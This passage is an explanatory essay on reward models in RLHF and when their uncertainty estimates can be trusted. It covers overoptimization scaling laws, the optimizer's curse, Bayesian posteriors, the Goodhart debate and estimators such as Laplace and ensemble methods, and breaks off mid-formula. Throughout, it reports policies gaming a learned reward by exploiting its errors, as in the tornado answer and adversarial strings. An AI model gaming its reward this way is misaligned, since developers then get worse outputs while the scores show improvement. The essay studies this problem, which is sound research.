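# When a reward model's uncertainty estimates can be trusted

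## Reward models, overoptimization and what uncertainty means here

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to track how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train language models on qualities that no program can check, such as tact or good prose. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model on those choices and then adjust a language model so that its responses score well. Researchers call this language model the policy.

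A reward model copies human judgment imperfectly, and training against it eventually reinforces responses that it scores too highly. Past some point the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. One remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each response and optimize cautiously where the uncertainty is large, but this works only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

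### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so reward models are trained on comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the one the rater rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

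To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 percent of raters would choose Ramaphosa. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. If the rater chose Ramaphosa, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the rater chose Zuma, the loss is about 1.46, and training pushes the two scores toward each other, with a stronger push than it would use to separate them in the first case. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace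 its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on this loss.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so two reward models may make identical predictions and still disagree on every raw score. These offsets have to be removed before disagreement between reward models can be read as uncertainty.

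The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human raters typically agree 60 to 75 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement because it predicts probabilities, but it treats all disagreement as chance variation around one shared reward.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. No training takes place, and n sets the pressure. To compare pressures, researchers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the one it started as. It is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. For best-of-n it satisfies

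KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly while the computation required grows in proportion to n. Beirami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as the exact value. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, the true divergence is zero for every n.

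Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring ones more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximizes

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales. With τ = 0.5, if one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. A smaller τ makes this factor larger, which means more optimization pressure.

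The KL penalty restrains the policy equally whether it moves toward kinds of output the reward model has learned well or toward kinds it has never seen. Eisenstein and colleagues object that KL regularization does not address errors in the reward model, and that a developer wants the policy to move when there is good reason to expect an improvement.

### Measuring overoptimization

Plotting overoptimization carefully was impractical when each point on the curve required thousands of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models, from 3 million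 to 3 billion parameters, whose scores served as the proxy reward. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves to it:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β how fast the gain decays, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently afterward. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that the parabola still fit. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning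 form is less trustworthy because its slope at the origin is infinite, so it cannot be right for very small d.

Larger proxies had smaller β and so tolerated more optimization. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had no advantage over stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The paper warns that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings.

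One of its examples uses the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy with 12 million parameters. Of ten responses, the one scored highest by the proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado and its swirling debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. At n = 30,000, for example, the proxy's top choice was a passage about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

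To explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off, Gao and colleagues first consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting on this proxy partly selects for high noise, so the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. The expected gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but more optimization never lowers it. They expect that the main cause of the fall is a shift in the responses themselves. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and optimization then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. If they are right, most of the damage happens where the reward model is extrapolating, which is where an uncertainty estimate should give warning.

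### What later experiments confirmed

Other researchers have repeatedly found the same rise and fall. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models, and added a case in which they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted the data in that paper well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well. This suggests that the rise and fall is well established, though its exact formula is still uncertain.

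Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This suggests that K should grow only as fast as log M, because beyond that point the policy moves further than the data can guide it. Log M grows slowly, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises its square root by only 40 percent. The derivation assumes that response quality is independent and normally distributed, which may not hold for real responses, but the experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. For the smallest proxy,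 log M fits almost as well as its square root.

The newest variation uses language-model judges, also called generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of giving only a score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against such judges and rated the stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. With one judge that reasoned in writing before its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to its usefulness in training. One judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than its later version, which had 82.3 percent accuracy.

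In all five of these experiments, a model supplies the "true" score. This makes the measurements practical, but it leaves open how closely the gold score tracks what people want. In one of the high-scoring runs of Raychev and colleagues, 94 percent of the policy's stories began with the same line. This repetition did not seem to lower the gold score, though a human editor might object to it.

### Where learned rewards are still in use

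Some developers now avoid the problem by training only on tasks that a program can grade. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose only prompts with automatically checkable answers, so that they never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

General-purpose assistants cannot go that far, and most of the recent recipes use different kinds of reward for different tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces reward models that output a single number with a generative judge that follows written grading criteria, and the judge is the same network as the policy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) pairs rule-based checkers for logic and code with a judge that compares each response to a fixed reference answer. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026)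 trains the model that teaches chat behavior to the final system mainly by RLHF with a generative reward model. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, generative judges and conventional reward models, and notes that the policy can exploit the conventional ones more easily.

Conventional reward models are also still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, optimized its policy against an off-the-shelf one with 8 billion parameters. The recipe in effect relied on human judgment about where the reward model could be trusted. It excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response met complex constraints.

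### Two kinds of uncertainty

Doing the same thing automatically, response by response, requires a way to express what a reward model does not know. Bayesian statistics offers one. The starting point is a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that describes what is plausible before any comparisons come in. Each comparison then shifts weight toward the reward functions that predicted it. The distribution that remains is the posterior:

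posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × product over all comparisons of σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This example uses two pairs of responses. The first pair is a jokey verse and a solemn verse for a retirement card, and the 200 raters who compared them split 100 to 100. The second pair is two long answers in Welsh about a shipping contract, but the preference data contain only short English conversations. For both pairs, we assume that the prior for the difference in reward is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2.

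For the verses, the 200 labels shrink that standard deviation to about 0.14. The posterior gives a 95 percent probability that between 43 and 57 percent of raters prefer the jokey verse. The next rater's choice is still a coin toss, and more votes won't change that. This remaining uncertainty, which comes from variation in the labels themselves, is called aleatoric.

No label bears on the Welsh answers, so the posterior is the same as the prior. The share who would prefer the first answer could be anywhere from 2 to 98 percent. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and a few dozen labels from Welsh-speaking lawyers would remove most of it.

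The best single prediction is 50 percent in both cases. An ordinary reward model, which outputs one number per response, may well give a difference near zero for both pairs, so its output would not distinguish them. The distinction matters for optimization because choosing the wrong contract advice could do a great deal of harm, while choosing the wrong verse would do almost none. A policy trained to maximize the reward model's score will also shift toward whichever unfamiliar responses the model happens to overrate.

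This kind of uncertainty appears in real reward models, whose preference data can settle familiar cases and leave others open. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same human preference data, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracies on held-out comparisons were nearly identical, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them widened the disagreement further.

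Several techniques turn this into a number for each response, including ensembles (several reward models trained side by side) and Laplace approximations (a bell curve fitted around one model's parameters). A developer can then optimize a pessimistic reward, which is the predicted reward lowered by an amount that grows with the uncertainty. But the uncertainty estimates depend on the same data and modeling assumptions as the reward itself. They can be small where the error is large, and a policy that exploits the error will then look safe. Pessimism therefore makes a system cautious where its reward model is unreliable only if the uncertainty estimates are high there, and someone has to check that they are.

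## What a correct posterior guarantees when the top-scoring response is selected

If a developer has the correct posterior and selects the response with the highest posterior mean, that response is on average exactly as good as predicted, no matter how many candidates the developer searched. This theorem is the basis for the hope that uncertainty estimates can prevent overoptimization. It assumes that the prior is right, that the model of how labels arise is right, that the true reward is among the hypotheses, and that the developer computes the posterior exactly. Real reward models probably violate all four assumptions to some degree.

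### The optimizer's curse

The theorem addresses a problem that predates reward models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

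Average disappointment is greatest when the true values are equal. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper reported this average as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.

The curse doesn't depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Write v for true values and e for estimates, and let s be the selected option and b the truly best one. Then

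e(s) − v(s) ≥ e(s) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first inequality holds because b has the highest true value, and the second because s has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

The curse comes from errors that differ between responses. Errors shared by all the responses don't contribute, because they can't affect which one is selected. The arbitrary offsets in Bradley-Terry scores are therefore harmless in best-of-n.

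Gelman (2026), in a post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes the forecast of the selected option's value too optimistic but does not by itself make the decision bad. In the three-option example, all the options are equally good, so choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm. The forecast still matters for a reward model, because a developer uses it to decide how far to optimize and whether to release the new policy.

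### Why a correct posterior avoids the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as data, combine them with a prior, and pick the option with the highest posterior mean.

To see why this works, let D be everything the developer knows when selecting, including the preference data and the candidate responses. Let r(i) be the true reward of response i, and m(i) = E[r(i) | D] its posterior mean. The selection rule picks a response I using only D and independent chance, such as a random seed. Once D is known, learning which response the rule picked therefore gives no further information about the rewards, and

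E[r(I) | D] = Σ P(I = i | D) × E[r(i) | D] = Σ P(I = i | D) × m(i) = E[m(I) | D]

The expected true reward of the selected response equals its expected posterior mean, regardless of the number of candidates. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, as long as training uses only D and random seeds.

A correct posterior also rules out overoptimization, at least on average. The expected true reward of the selected response equals the highest posterior mean among the candidates. Adding candidates can't lower that maximum, so it can't lower the expected true reward.

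The result is compatible with the curse because the two concern different kinds of unbiasedness. Smith and Winkler's raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, while posterior means are unbiased given the data. A developer choosing a response knows the data but not the true values, so unbiasedness given the data is the relevant kind. An ordinary reward model's scores need not be posterior means, so the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured is not a counterexample to the result.

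A developer who has a correct posterior and cares only about average reward has no reason to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, because the posterior mean already discounts unreliable scores. Suppose quality has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. One response scores 2.0 with a noise variance of 1, so its posterior mean is 2.0/(1 + 1) = 1.0. Another scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25, so its posterior mean is 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2. The developer picks the second, although its raw score is lower.

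A developer who optimizes a pessimistic reward therefore has another reason for doing so. The developer may be risk-averse, because a terrible answer does more harm than an excellent one does good, or may distrust the posterior. These motives call for different penalties. A penalty for risk aversion depends on the stakes, which the developer can judge by thinking about the application, but a penalty for distrust depends on how wrong the posterior is, which only outside evidence can show.

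The proof also requires D to include everything that influenced the selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study this condition for A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on a random share of its users. They prove that the posterior needs no correction for selection when each test concerns a new change whose effect comes from the prior. A team that tests one change many times and analyzes only the successes does need a correction, because it has discarded data. They also simulated launches that required good results on two correlated metrics, then analyzed only one of the metrics. The standard Bayesian estimate was too low because it ignored the favorable evidence from the other metric. A similar error would occur if an engineer rejected policies with embarrassing samples and then compared the remaining policies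 by posterior mean alone.

### A worked example

Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score equals quality plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Scores then have variance 2, and the correct posterior mean of quality is half the score. Gao and colleagues derived the same fraction for the gain in gold reward under independent noise.

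When the top-scoring of 100 responses is selected, its score averages about 3.55 and its true quality averages 1.77. Taking the score at face value therefore overestimates quality by an average of 1.77, while the correct posterior's prediction averages 1.77 and matches the true quality on average.

Suppose a third analyst believes the noise variance is 0.25. This could happen if each score averages four ratings and the analyst assumes the raters erred independently, when all four made the same mistake. This analyst multiplies scores by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and predicts 2.84, which is about 1.06 too high.

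| Responses drawn | Average top score | True quality, and the correct prediction | Prediction with noise variance 0.25 | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.74 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.67 | 1.38 |

Without selection, the mistake has no effect on the average, but its effect grows with the amount of selection. An analyst who errs the other way, by assuming a noise variance of 4, underestimates the top-scoring response by the same 1.06 at n = 100.

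All three analysts pick the same response, because each multiplies every score by a constant. The noise is independent of quality, so the selected response's true quality also keeps rising with n, and the example produces disappointment without overoptimization.

### Where the prior comes from

Mudd and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments to test how much the choice of prior matters. They kept the experiments that passed a significance test and compared the estimated effects with the true ones. With the right prior, the Bayesian estimates showed no bias after selection, however strict the test. When the true effects were well above the prior's mean, the estimates were too low. When a few true effects were far larger than a normal prior allows, the Bayesian estimates could be worse than the raw ones.

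An approximate prior can still help. Mudd and colleagues compared the original estimates from 167 Meta experiments with the results when Meta repeated them on new samples. A single prior for all the experiments reduced the average error by 12 percent compared with the raw estimates. A version that shrank large effects less reduced it by 21 percent.

Meta could estimate its prior from a record of past experiments, but a developer of reward models has no comparable record of true reward functions. This makes Ben-Haim's objection to the Bayesian remedy, "where do you get these pdf's?", harder to answer here. In practice, the network's architecture, pretraining and regularization determine the prior, and nobody chose it to describe human preferences.

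### Whether the true reward is among the hypotheses

In 2019, AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski discussed a deeper version of this problem in an exchange about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimize it. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) argued that an AI system that properly accounts for all its uncertainty about the goal no longer has a Goodhart problem.

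Demski (2019) replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the argument works only if the prior is objectively correct. A common weaker assumption is realizability, which requires at least one of the hypotheses to be true. Without it, Bayesian updating has no general guarantee of calibration, and its estimates can stay systematically too high even as evidence of the bias accumulates. Suppose reward rises steadily with length under every hypothesis, but readers' actual preference peaks at 300 words. More data will change the weights on the hypotheses, but their weighted average will still rise past 300 words.

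Demski also doubted that averaging helps much even when the true reward function is among the hypotheses. If optimizing one flawed reward function is dangerous, so is optimizing an average of several, because the average is also flawed. An optimizer may choose a response that scores badly under the true function because it scores well under the rest, and Demski noted that in the worst case nothing protects a hypothesis with less than half the weight. Suppose the true reward function has a weight of 40 percent. A response that scores −4 under it and 3 under all the others has an average of 0.2, so it beats a safe response that scores 0.1 under every hypothesis.

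If the weights are correct, though, a risk-neutral developer should accept this gamble, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. Anyone alarmed by it is either risk-averse or doubts the 60 percent figure.

In the comments, Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. His plan was to define the correct preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so they would be in the set by definition. He disputed the point about half the weight, which he said assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If each candidate reward function drops steeply when some important ingredient is missing, optimizing the average will tend to preserve all the ingredients. Demski accepted that further assumptions could help. He suggested that hypotheses fitted to the same data should mostly agree, but expected strong optimization to find unusual cases where they do not.

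Armstrong later argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that some behavior that looks like a Goodhart failure is the best choice given the stated uncertainty, and that people fear it because they know something they left out of the model. His post *All I know is Goodhart* shows how to add some of that knowledge back, by using the expectation that maximizing a proxy will turn out worse than a default policy to rule out some candidate reward functions.

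Demski and Armstrong agree about most of the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone can write down a good enough set of hypotheses. Demski's doubts seem better founded for today's reward models. The hypotheses for these models are the functions that a particular network can represent, combined with a formula that assumes all raters share a single reward, and nothing ensures that this set includes the truth.

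### An accurate model that promises too much

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model with very small errors may still not be close enough to the truth. In the paper's example, a decision maker chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from zero to a peak, then falls back to zero at the maximum dose. The decision maker has unlimited data from randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin.

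If the benefit peaks at 1 at a dose of 0.99, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.003. Because the line keeps rising, the decision maker picks the maximum dose, expects a benefit of 0.995 and gets none. As the peak moves closer to the maximum dose, the mean squared error approaches zero, while the gap between expected and actual benefit approaches 1.

Splitting the data doesn't help, since every part of an unlimited dataset gives the same line. Bayesian inference doesn't help either if straight lines are the only hypotheses. With unlimited data, the posterior for the slope has no width, so the decision maker would be certain of a benefit that doesn't exist.

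Bastani and colleagues call this model well calibrated, which is only loosely true. Its predictions match the outcomes over almost the whole range, but for doses above 0.99 the line predicts a benefit of about 0.99, while the true benefit averages 0.5. A check averaged over all the data would barely show this error, but looking only at the highest predictions would reveal it.

In another construction, the model family includes the true model, but regularization distorts the fit. Each refugee has one trait that affects employment equally in two cities, and nearly all the records come from the second city. The data barely show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in the second city. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model then predicts a gain from moving some refugees to the first city. This gain does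 not exist, but models fitted to fresh samples also predict it.

Bastani and colleagues found similar results in a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to 43 American locations, with outcomes generated so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real refugees, which used the same method, ranged from 22 to 75 percent. Bastani and colleagues also sampled 55 recent papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 evaluated decisions with this kind of model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions. A developer who cites a higher reward-model score as proof that a policy improved is evaluating it in the same way.

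These experiments used single fitted models, so they do not directly test posteriors. In the refugee example, a Bayesian analyst who has no records from the first city and considers the two explanations equally likely would also predict half the possible gain, but would report that the true figure could be zero or twice the prediction. The prediction is right on average over the two possibilities, but only one of them is true, and it applies to every refugee at once.

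### Heavy-tailed errors

The worked example assumed normal noise, which makes huge errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when such errors are more common. They define the score as true quality plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

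Suppose the error in the score is independent of true quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because nearly all of those responses score highly because of a huge error. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality instead grows without bound.

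A KL penalty does not protect against heavy tails. A policy can raise the probability of scores above some large value t to about c/t, which adds roughly c to its average score. This requires a KL divergence of about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of such scores. With heavy tails, this divergence goes to zero as t grows. The policy can therefore reach a very high average score while staying almost identical to its starting point, with no improvement in quality.

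A correct posterior would handle this case. Suppose quality is normally distributed, as in the worked example, but the noise follows a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance. A score of 3 then implies an expected quality of about 0.7, and a score of 10 implies only about 0.2. An optimizer that maximized the posterior mean would therefore choose the response that scored 3. Heavy tails are catastrophic for a developer who trusts the raw score or assumes normal noise, because that developer would choose the response that scored 10.

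The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to produce heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. A search for adversarial text found strings that scored only modestly higher. These strings were so improbable that using one of them 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. The evidence comes from two small reward models and an incomplete search, and it concerns the scores rather than the errors, which could in principle behave differently.

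If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores responses perfectly unless their quality lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The score is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to responses in that middle range that received large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality approaches 0 as the score rises. The correct limit is 1, because responses near the top of the range need less noise to reach a given score. Their point still holds, since even the highest scores predict an average quality of only about 1, which many unselected responses exceed.

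### Disappointment as evidence

Under a correct posterior, the selected response is not predictably worse than its estimate, so a developer who repeatedly finds selected responses worse than estimated has evidence that the posterior is wrong. To get that evidence, the developer needs a measure of quality from outside the model, such as new human labels on the selected responses.

The amount of disappointment that counts as systematic depends on how the errors are correlated. In the worked example, the correct posterior gives each selected response a variance of 0.5. If the errors on 1,000 prompts are independent, the average disappointment has a standard deviation of 0.022, and an average of 0.1 would be strong evidence against the posterior. But one mistaken belief about what people like can affect every prompt, as it affected every refugee. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1,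 the standard deviation is 0.22, and an average of 0.1 is unremarkable. A fair test therefore needs the posterior's joint predictions for many responses, not just separate error bars for each one.

The cause of a clear failure can't be identified from the shortfall alone, because an understated noise variance, a missing hypothesis and a poor approximation can all produce the same one. Good results at low optimization pressure are weak evidence that the posterior is right, since the analyst who understated the noise was still correct on average when nobody selected the top-scoring response.

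## How uncertainty about rewards is estimated

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it. Each approximation varies part of the reward model and holds the rest fixed, so the spread of predicted rewards reflects uncertainty about only the part that varies. The simplest approximation varies a single layer on top of a frozen network. Its posterior has a short formula, which makes it a useful standard of comparison for the other methods.

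### A Bayesian last layer

For each prompt and response, the reward model computes a list of numbers z, called features. Its last layer takes a weighted sum of the features to get the reward, r = θ·z, where θ is the list of weights. One method freezes the earlier layers, so only θ is uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty estimators, includes this method as a "Bayesian linear head".

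The prior treats each weight as normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision (precision is the reciprocal of variance). Let Δz be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

Σ −log σ(θ·Δz) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Write p = σ(θ·Δz) for the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The first derivative of one comparison's loss is −(1 − p)Δz, and the second is p(1 − p)ΔzΔz′, where the prime marks a transpose. The second derivatives of the whole expression therefore form the matrix

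H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)ΔzΔz′

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on its peak, with covariance H⁻¹. The reward is linear in θ, so it also has a normal distribution, with standard deviation

u(z) = √(z′H⁻¹z)

Each comparison adds precision only in the direction in which its two responses differ. It adds less when the model could already predict the outcome, because each comparison is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred over the other. This weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

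Suppose the two features are a response's length and the number of court cases it cites, and the prior precision is 1. The data contain 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of length and cite the same number of cases. Raters split evenly, so each comparison has weight 0.25. Then H has 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 in the entry for length, 1 in the entry for citations and zeros elsewhere. The standard deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.20, for one unit of length and 1 for one unit of citations. With 1,000 such comparisons, the standard deviation for length falls to 0.06, but the one for citations stays at 1.

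Suppose some of the cited cases are invented, and the features don't capture this. Two responses that differ only in whether their cases exist then have the same z. They get the same reward, and the estimated uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is exactly zero, no matter how strongly a lawyer would prefer one of them. More such comparisons wouldn't help, because each has Δz = 0 and adds nothing to H.

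Implementation details also affect the estimates. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights p(1 − p) in its own runs so that it can update H one comparison at a time. In the example, this changes the entry for length from 26 to 101 and halves its standard deviation to 0.10, while the standard deviation for citations stays at 1. Rescaling all the uncertainties afterward can't correct this, because the ratio between them has changed. Training code also often averages the loss over the n comparisons instead of summing it, in which case a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² corresponds to a prior precision of nλ.

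### Several heads, or dropout, on the same features

A developer can train several heads on the same frozen features and measure how much they disagree, instead of calculating a posterior for one head. *RewardUQ* does this with small neural networks, using the average of their outputs as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

If the heads are linear and an ordinary penalty pulls their weights toward zero, the loss has a single minimum, so every head learns the same weights regardless of its random seed. To keep the heads different, *RewardUQ* instead penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. Where the comparisons give no information, a linear head keeps its starting weights, so the heads' predictions differ as much as they did before training. Some researchers also bootstrap the data by training each head on a random resample of the comparisons.

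Dropout needs only one trained model. During training, it switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which is a common way to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves this on at prediction time, runs the model several times and measures the spread. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning methods, note that researchers have interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference. For a linear head with dropout rate q on its features, the spread is

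√(q/(1 − q) × Σ θᵢ²zᵢ²)

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. A feature whose weight is zero contributes no uncertainty, whether thousands of raters showed that it doesn't matter or no comparison ever tested it. Dropout in deeper layers is more complicated, but the developer still sets the scale of the uncertainty by choosing the dropout rate.

The methods produce very different estimates in the example with 100 comparisons. The table is for linear heads trained to convergence from starting weights drawn from the prior.

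| Method | Uncertainty for length | Uncertainty for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.20 | 1 |
| Heads with different seeds, pulled toward zero | 0 | 0 |
| Heads pulled toward their own starting weights | 0.04 | 1 |
| The same, with bootstrapped comparisons | 0.20 | 1 |
| Dropout on the features | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row matches the first because bootstrapping supplies the variation from the limited sample of labels and the random starting weights supply the variation from the prior. Heads that differ only in their random starting weights understate the uncertainty about length by a factor of five. Dropout gives zero uncertainty for length because the raters split evenly, which makes the learned weight zero.

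### Letting the features change

All of these methods treat the features as fixed. An estimator has to vary weights deeper in the network to capture uncertainty about the features, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

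The most direct use of LoRA is to train several adapters. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) first trains a shared network on a subset of the preference data, then gives each ensemble member its own adapter and last layer. Every member therefore starts with any errors the shared network learned in the first stage.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) showed that a Laplace approximation also works on adapters. Its method, Laplace-LoRA, trains the adapters as usual and then estimates the curvature of the posterior around the trained weights. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 6 million adapter parameters, so the full curvature matrix would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA approximates it with a separate block for each adapter matrix. Each block combines a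 matrix summarizing the layer's inputs with one summarizing its gradients, and the method compresses the larger of the two to low rank.

To turn uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about an output, Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + g(x)′(θ − θ*)

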